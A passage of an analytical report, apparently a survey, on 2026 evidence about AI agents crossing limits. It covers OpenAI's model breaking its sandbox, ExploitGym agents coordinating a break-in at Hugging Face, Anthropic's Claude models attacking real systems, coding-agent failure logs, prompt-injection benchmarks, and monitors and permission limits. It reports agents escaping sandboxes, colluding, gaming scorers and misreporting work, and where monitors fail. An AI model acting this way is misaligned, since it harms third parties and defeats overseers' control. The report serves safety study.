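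### Safety scores and general capability

A model's safety score can also improve simply because the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on general benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score across models. Many followed it closely, so a company could report progress on them merely by making its models more capable. Others, including some tests of bias and resistance to misuse, did not.

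The study applied a broader version of a check that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022, which counts only safety improvements beyond those expected from capability alone. Its models and many of its benchmarks are now old, so the correlations it found may no longer hold, but the method is still useful.

Comparing Astra with Sol can't provide this check, because Astra was both more capable and trained differently. The fall in unauthorised transactions may have come partly from better understanding of instructions and partly from alignment training. The cause hardly matters to a customer who wants fewer accidents, but it matters for rogue behaviour because better understanding could also help a model plan and conceal misbehaviour. Monitorability fell as capability rose, so even if greater capability improves some safety scores, it doesn't improve them all.

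It matters equally whether a model is safe because it behaves well or because it isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their safeguards or alignment training.

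To see the difference, suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something catastrophic, to be capable of it, and to escape the safeguards. The probability is then roughly

*P*(attempt) × *P*(capable) × *P*(not stopped)

With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the result is 0.05%. If a later model is capable enough to raise the middle figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the result is 2.5%, 50 times as high. Halving the rate of attempts would then reduce it only to 1.25%. Meanwhile, the company's figures for everyday accidents could improve, because a more capable model would probably misunderstand fewer instructions.

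## Incident investigations: when agents crossed their limits

Developers build safety tests around the failures they expect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents that had crossed limits in ways the companies' tests had not covered. Investigators used records of the agents' actions and reasoning to work out what had happened. All the incidents took place during internal use or testing.

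### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. In one trial, the same model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, but the contest asked participants to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox should have blocked the submission, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result.

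OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The harm was slight, but the company could not undo it.

The model was apparently trying to finish the job as the contest described it. It may have followed the wrong instruction by mistake, since the two instructions conflicted and OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. The hour it spent defeating a barrier is harder to explain as a mistake. The episode probably began as a mistake and became rogue behaviour when the model reached the sandbox.

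Consistent instructions might have prevented the attempt, and a sandbox without the weakness would have prevented the publication whatever the model's reasons. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so the sandbox's success in containing them was weak evidence that it would contain a more persistent model, which is what OpenAI had been trying to produce.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

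- It built new evaluations from the incidents. It says that improving the model's results on these also made its behaviour safer in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions throughout long sessions and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the model should continue.
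- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Checks that judge one action at a time can miss an agent going beyond its task, because each step may look ordinary. The PocketOS agent read a file, found a key and used it, all of which are normal steps in programming. Whole-session monitoring covers the original request and everything since, so it has a better chance of detecting when such steps exceed the task, whether the agent is confused or disobedient.

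OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The low severity was partly luck, because that command timed out.

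OpenAI notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, because of randomness and because the company couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. It published no counts, so the test doesn't give a figure for recall. The replayed situations also came from the same period of use that inspired the safeguards, which probably made the misbehaviour easier to catch than a new kind of failure.

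The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This record is hard to interpret because the company did not report the number of sessions or the monitor's recall. It was also still adjusting the monitor to interrupt legitimate work less often.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues agree on the main events.

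OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other routes. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products.

The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They gained access to 41 of Hugging Face's servers, some internal data and four private code repositories.

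Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators think a substantial share are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The agents had soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a public description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. For about 60 this was the main motive, while about 30 mostly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's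 version of the test didn't check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

This was rogue behaviour, because the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack joined in. Similarly, agents in Vaid's experiments usually cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Here, however, the agents were also exchanging instructions and tools.

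A few agents refused to take part, and others rejected a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because they considered it manipulative. But none alerted a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

### Broken tasks and missed warnings

The break-in was deliberate, but it grew out of ordinary defects in training and testing. In May, an agent in training needed a file that its environment didn't provide, so it left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI's technical report describes another agent that had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice website that offered no way to set that time. The agent took unauthorised control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

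OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. This fits the experiments in which models learned to cheat on flawed tasks, though it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the break-in. Developers have reason to repair such tasks anyway, and doing so would also have removed much of the agents' incentive to look for a way out.

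The company missed several opportunities to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The leaders of the response didn't yet understand the board's significance, and testing resumed on July 7.

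Agents were communicating again by the next day. Many of the attackers' runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on July 13. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until July 19, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal programming agents, but not of the agents in this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' recall on these kinds of behaviour during its investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the run continue in June.

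The missing product safeguards might have helped even earlier. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its usual product instructions and software reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the agents would often have respected a limit if OpenAI had emphasised it. The safeguards may not work as well on a system that has already decided to disobey.

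OpenAI shut down the research model, strengthened its sandboxes and restricted internet access. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New training rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

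Most of these changes would also help prevent accidents. An agent that stops when its task makes no sense is less likely to delete the wrong files, and staff can follow a rule for pausing without deciding whether the agent meant harm. The lesson about trusting other agents is more specific, but it could also protect an agent from another agent that is merely mistaken.

### Anthropic's four incidents

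OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August, in records that the first search had missed.

In each case, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

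- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, copied data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
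- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

Anthropic initially considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that view and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

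Mythos 5's case worried Anthropic most. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded this after only about 1% of its actions.

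Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model may therefore have recognised the risk when it committed to the plan but no longer recognised it later.

To test whether the model was simply mistaken about its surroundings, Anthropic replayed the episode from just before the model committed to its plan and changed what it saw. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was live made it abandon its original route every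 time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

A reminder to stay within the exercise also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic cautions that all these replays began partway through the run, so the model's own earlier misconduct may have encouraged it to continue.

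The four incidents fall into more than one category. Opus 4.7's attacks were largely accidental, because it misunderstood what it was allowed to attack, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the target was off limits. It was still reckless not to check. The internal research model acted mostly by mistake and then did the right thing, though in most replays it carried on instead. Mythos 5's conduct was probably a mixture of accident and rogue behaviour. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was reasoning dishonestly, but ignorance alone doesn't explain why it disregarded the evidence.

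Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of the models' beliefs or goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this one layer. Its partners must now check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the internet turns out to be reachable, whereas a false claim can lead the model to misread everything that follows.

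Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning led it to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. Reading the reasoning made this monitor worse, even though Mythos 5 apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, where the agent openly planned to cheat, reading the reasoning had greatly improved recall.

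For its own tests, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it gives no recall figure.

### Did flawed training contribute?

Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training tasks partly caused the incidents. In April 2026, before it knew of any of them, it had paused other changes to its training tasks for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

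To test the connection, the company trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training and several released Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment is better evidence than the incidents that closing loopholes can prevent such behaviour, because the researchers could compare the model before and after the training.

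However, this doesn't fully explain Mythos 5. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause. In a separate test, more alignment training did reduce biased reasoning.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. The difference is encouraging, but the test cannot show whether the newer models would have stopped on the real internet.

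### Catching attempts and removing the motive

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing a candid account. But he objected that the new safeguards mainly caught attempts and left the model willing to make them. He accepted that better memory for instructions might help somewhat, but doubted that the model had simply forgotten to stay in its sandbox. He thought it was putting its goal ahead of its instructions. He warned that developers who repeatedly patch individual failures without correcting the cause will face trouble when models become better at escaping.

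OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure. It therefore gives a model to a limited number of people under close monitoring, pauses when something goes wrong, and uses what it learns to improve its tests, training and safeguards. Its experience with the long-running model supports part of this argument, because the failures were discovered while their consequences were still small.

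The Hugging Face break-in gives Mowshowitz's objection some support. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes that its agents had used and erased their message board. But it didn't change the research model, which had learned during training to look for such routes. When testing resumed, the agents found another within about a day.

The break-in is weaker evidence against OpenAI's approach as the company describes it. That approach depends on limited use and close monitoring, but this test involved tens of thousands of agents and ran without the reasoning monitors. Besides catching attempts, OpenAI withdrew the model after the incident and began training others to stop when a task is broken, which directly addresses one of the motives.

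Developers can check whether such training has changed a model's behaviour more generally by testing it on limits unlike those in its training. GPT-6 Astra had promising results on tests that OpenAI built after training it, although its reasoning is harder to monitor. Evaluations built from incidents are useful here only while they are kept out of training, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail results showed.

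These evaluations are also limited to the kinds of problems that past incidents revealed. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a model on a task that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted area. It now does, but it expects other gaps to remain.

### Rates, undetected cases and concealment

None of these investigations can show how often agents cross their limits. Anthropic's first review found that agents did so in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. But the review does not report how many of the 141,006 runs gave a model both a working connection and a reason to use it, so the rate among models that had the opportunity could be much higher. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but they made up at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI had launched. Neither figure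 predicts what a different model would do on a different task.

The investigators may also have missed cases. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them. After finding its fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected by an automatic filter. It found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about obvious cases, but the search would miss anything that the filter or Claude overlooked.

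Wijk and colleagues had a similar difficulty during their six days at OpenAI. They could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

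The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. These questions were outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

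The agents in these cases made little effort to hide from people. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI learned of its long-running model's escape because the model published its result, and that an escape for another purpose might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its four incidents. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic scorer. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

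One of those investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A more capable system that tried to stay hidden might leave no evidence.

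## Records of everyday use and the effect of limiting permissions

Logs of ordinary sessions show what goes wrong in everyday work better than incident reports do. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents. Chat histories that developers published on GitHub between September 2024 and April 2026 supplied 14,789 sessions, and the other 5,785 came from developers who opted in to a logging service in early 2026. Some developers used the agent inside a code editor, and others used it from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

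The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of them because the log didn't support the claim, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled each episode, sometimes with more than one kind of failure, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

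| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
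| Issued malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In 90.5% of failure episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. In one of them, an agent destroyed user data by changing the settings of a login system.

That figure is only a rough guide to the risk. The model's severity labels matched those of human experts just 64% of the time, and the logs contain only damage that someone noticed and complained about. Developers also stopped some mistakes before they could spread. Tang and colleagues stress that in 91.5% of the cases where a log showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after someone objected. This is partly because they looked only for failures that drew an objection, but it is still a reason for caution about agents that work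 overnight with nobody to object.

### Fewer bugs, more ignored instructions

The number of failures per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach came to make up a smaller share of failures, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share. The rise in the share of broken constraints was statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise for inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either group alone, so it may come partly from the growing number of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common.

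Broken constraints can make up a larger share of failures even when agents break constraints less often. Suppose 1,000 messages once led to 100 failures, 30 of them broken constraints, and now lead to 60 failures, 24 of them broken constraints. The share has risen from 30% to 40%, while the rate has fallen from 30 to 24 per 1,000 messages.

The trend is still relevant to rogue behaviour, because a rogue system would also break its operators' limits and might misreport what it had done. In 27.6% of the episodes with an inaccurate self-report, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition. Broken constraints and faulty code appeared in the same session less often than chance would predict. This suggests that writing correct code and obeying instructions are partly separate abilities, so agents that get better at coding may not get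 better at following instructions.

None of this is evidence of hidden aims. Many of the broken constraints were trivial, such as continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had said to stop. In a typical false report, an agent declared all ten parts of a task complete, and the developer immediately hit an error about a missing database column. An agent with something to hide would have little reason to make a claim so easily disproved. For about 48% of inaccurate self-reports, the log didn't show the cause, let alone whether the agent knew the report was false.

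Tang and colleagues suggest the more ordinary explanation that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than obedience and honest reporting, because the last two are harder to measure. Reward hacking could produce the same pattern. The study also can't rule out hidden aims, since a successful deception would have drawn no objection.

### Finishing the task unsafely

A user who judges an agent by whether it finished the job may overlook harm done along the way. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 76 workplace tasks into 328 test cases. In each case, an attacker had planted harmful instructions in one place, such as a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. The researchers ran every case on 20 combinations of a language model and the software around it, for a total of 6,560 runs. In 68.0% of all runs, the agent triggered a signal that the researchers had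 defined in advance as unsafe. In 66.22% of all runs, it did so and also finished the task.

Every test case contained an attack, so the 66.22% figure does not measure how often agents behave unsafely in real use. The test software also answered the agents' permission prompts automatically, so nobody could refuse. If one real task in a thousand contained such an attack and agents were equally susceptible, attacks would lead to unsafe but finished work in about 0.07% of tasks. The result is better evidence that task completion is a poor indicator of safety, since 70.65% of the runs that finished the task were unsafe.

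Agents can also complete a task unsafely when there is no attacker. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 tasks in which the request is harmless but the agent could carry it out in a harmful way. In one, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 37.3%. The researchers began with tasks on which an earlier model had usually acted unsafely, so these aren't everyday rates either.

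### Four limits and one deleted database

Four measures limit damage whatever its cause:

- Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. An agent that diagnoses a fault might be able to read every log but change nothing.
- Separate credentials mean that no key within the agent's reach opens both the live data and the backups.
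- Confirmation means that an irreversible step waits for a person's approval.
- Backups and undo let people restore what an agent has destroyed.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) summarises the principle behind the first two as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius". The blast radius is everything that a single mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs new authorisation. A warning in the agent's instructions may make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius.

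The PocketOS deletion is a good case for testing these measures because both the customer and the cloud provider, Railway, published accounts of it. PocketOS's founder wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew that the data could be recovered. The agent had found a key that he had created to add and remove web addresses. He hadn't realised that anyone holding it could also delete storage anywhere in the account.

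Crane complained that Railway's keys could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could restrict a key to one project and one environment, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious. By that account, Crane could have used a key that worked only in the test environment, but apparently not one that worked only for web addresses.

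The agent then sent one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out at once. Anyone who deleted the same storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent by software had no undo period. Another customer had lost a database in the same way on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the undo period covered only website deletions. Railway closed this gap after the PocketOS case, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

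| Measure | Situation at PocketOS | Likely effect of the measure | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The key covered the whole account | Railway refuses the request | A broader key elsewhere within the agent's reach |
| Separate credentials for backups | The same request removed the backups from view | Crane restores recent data himself | A route to the backup account |
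| Confirmation | None for requests sent by software | Crane learns that the agent wants to delete live storage | A person who approves without reading |
| Undo | Available only on the website | Crane reverses the deletion within minutes | Nobody notices in time |

The first measure would have prevented the deletion, and undo would have limited it to a brief interruption. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour undo window would have been long enough. He had to restore a three-month-old copy and help his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. The OECD puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

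Crane proposes a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" in a box would prevent accidental deletions by a person, but an agent that has decided to delete something can type the word.

### How people oversee agents in practice

Confirmation works only if the person confirming pays attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked and saw little need to, because most gave it small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, for which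 checking only at the end is riskier.

Reviewing the results was tiring, partly because the agents wrote so much code and partly because the developers hadn't written it themselves. Some still read every line. Others had adopted shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
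- They skimmed the agent's outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

These shortcuts save time when an agent is honest and makes occasional mistakes. They give much less protection against an agent that departs from its plan, games the tests or misreports its work, and they would help a rogue system most of all. Dhanorkar and colleagues see them as a practical response to having too much to review. The study had few participants, mostly from one company, so it can't be used to estimate how common each shortcut is.

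Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts asking them to permit individual actions by the agent, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with these prompts switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

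The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the company's automatic check caught 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the published counts, the automatic check missed 116 commands and people caught only 6 of those, so using both would still have missed 110. The testers might have been more careful with their own data than they were on an unfamiliar project where they had nothing at stake. The study also supports a product decision by the company that ran it. But the gap is so large that having people approve every command looks like a poor safeguard.

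People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This supports Jarmak's advice to ask for approval for meaningful steps, such as deploying a particular version of one service, instead of for every low-level command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

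Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

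Apollo Research ran a test more relevant to rogue behaviour, inserting artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. But Apollo wrote the attacks, and an agent that learned what the check lets through might evade it more often.

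### Limits on a system that wants more access

Permission limits have a clear advantage over monitors as protection against a rogue system because developers can test them without convincingly imitating rogue behaviour. An engineer can attempt the forbidden action with the agent's credentials and see whether the database rejects it. The sender's motive doesn't affect the database's response, so the result applies to rogue acts too. Jarmak recommends also checking that the permitted action works while neighbouring destructive ones fail, and repeating the tests whenever someone changes a role or a tool.

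However, such a test covers only the routes the engineer thinks of, and an agent may be able to obtain much more access than it was granted. To find the real limit, an engineer would start with everything the agent can reach directly, add whatever those things give access to, and repeat until nothing new appears. At PocketOS, the agent got from the project files to a key, from the key to the whole account, and from there to the live database. Jarmak lists further routes, such as taking on an administrator's role, editing an access policy or asking a less restricted service to do the work.

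A rogue agent would have reason to search for such a chain, but access can also grow by mistake. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check blocked the action.

Enforcing the limits outside the agent makes them harder to evade. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) had the operating system restrict the network connections, files and privileges of 12 coding agents. Neither the agents nor any program they started could regain the privileges they had lost. When the system blocked an action, some agents tried again, some looked for another way and some gave up. Users often want an agent to look for another way, but the same persistence led OpenAI's long-running model to escape its sandbox. Davidovich and colleagues measured how well the agents worked under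 restrictions, but not how hard they tried to escape them.

The strictest policy also lowered the agents' success rates by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost of a task by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. These effects give companies a reason to loosen their limits, just as many users of Claude Code switched off its prompts, and the limits may then be weakest where agents do the most valuable work.

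Even perfectly enforced limits don't prevent all harm. In the calendar example, the agent was allowed to create the event, and the harm came from the words it wrote. An agent that can only read files may still disclose them. Undo works only if someone notices the damage in time. Crane noticed within minutes that his database was gone, but a system that altered a few records each week could go unnoticed for longer than a 48-hour undo window, and new backups would preserve the altered records.

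Jarmak found no controlled comparisons of these containment practices, only incident reports and accounts from single organisations. The argument that they would restrain a rogue system therefore rests mainly on how they work. That argument is strong for a backup that the system cannot reach through any chain of permissions, but much weaker for limits on an agent whose job includes managing accounts and access rules, because it may be able to change its own limits.
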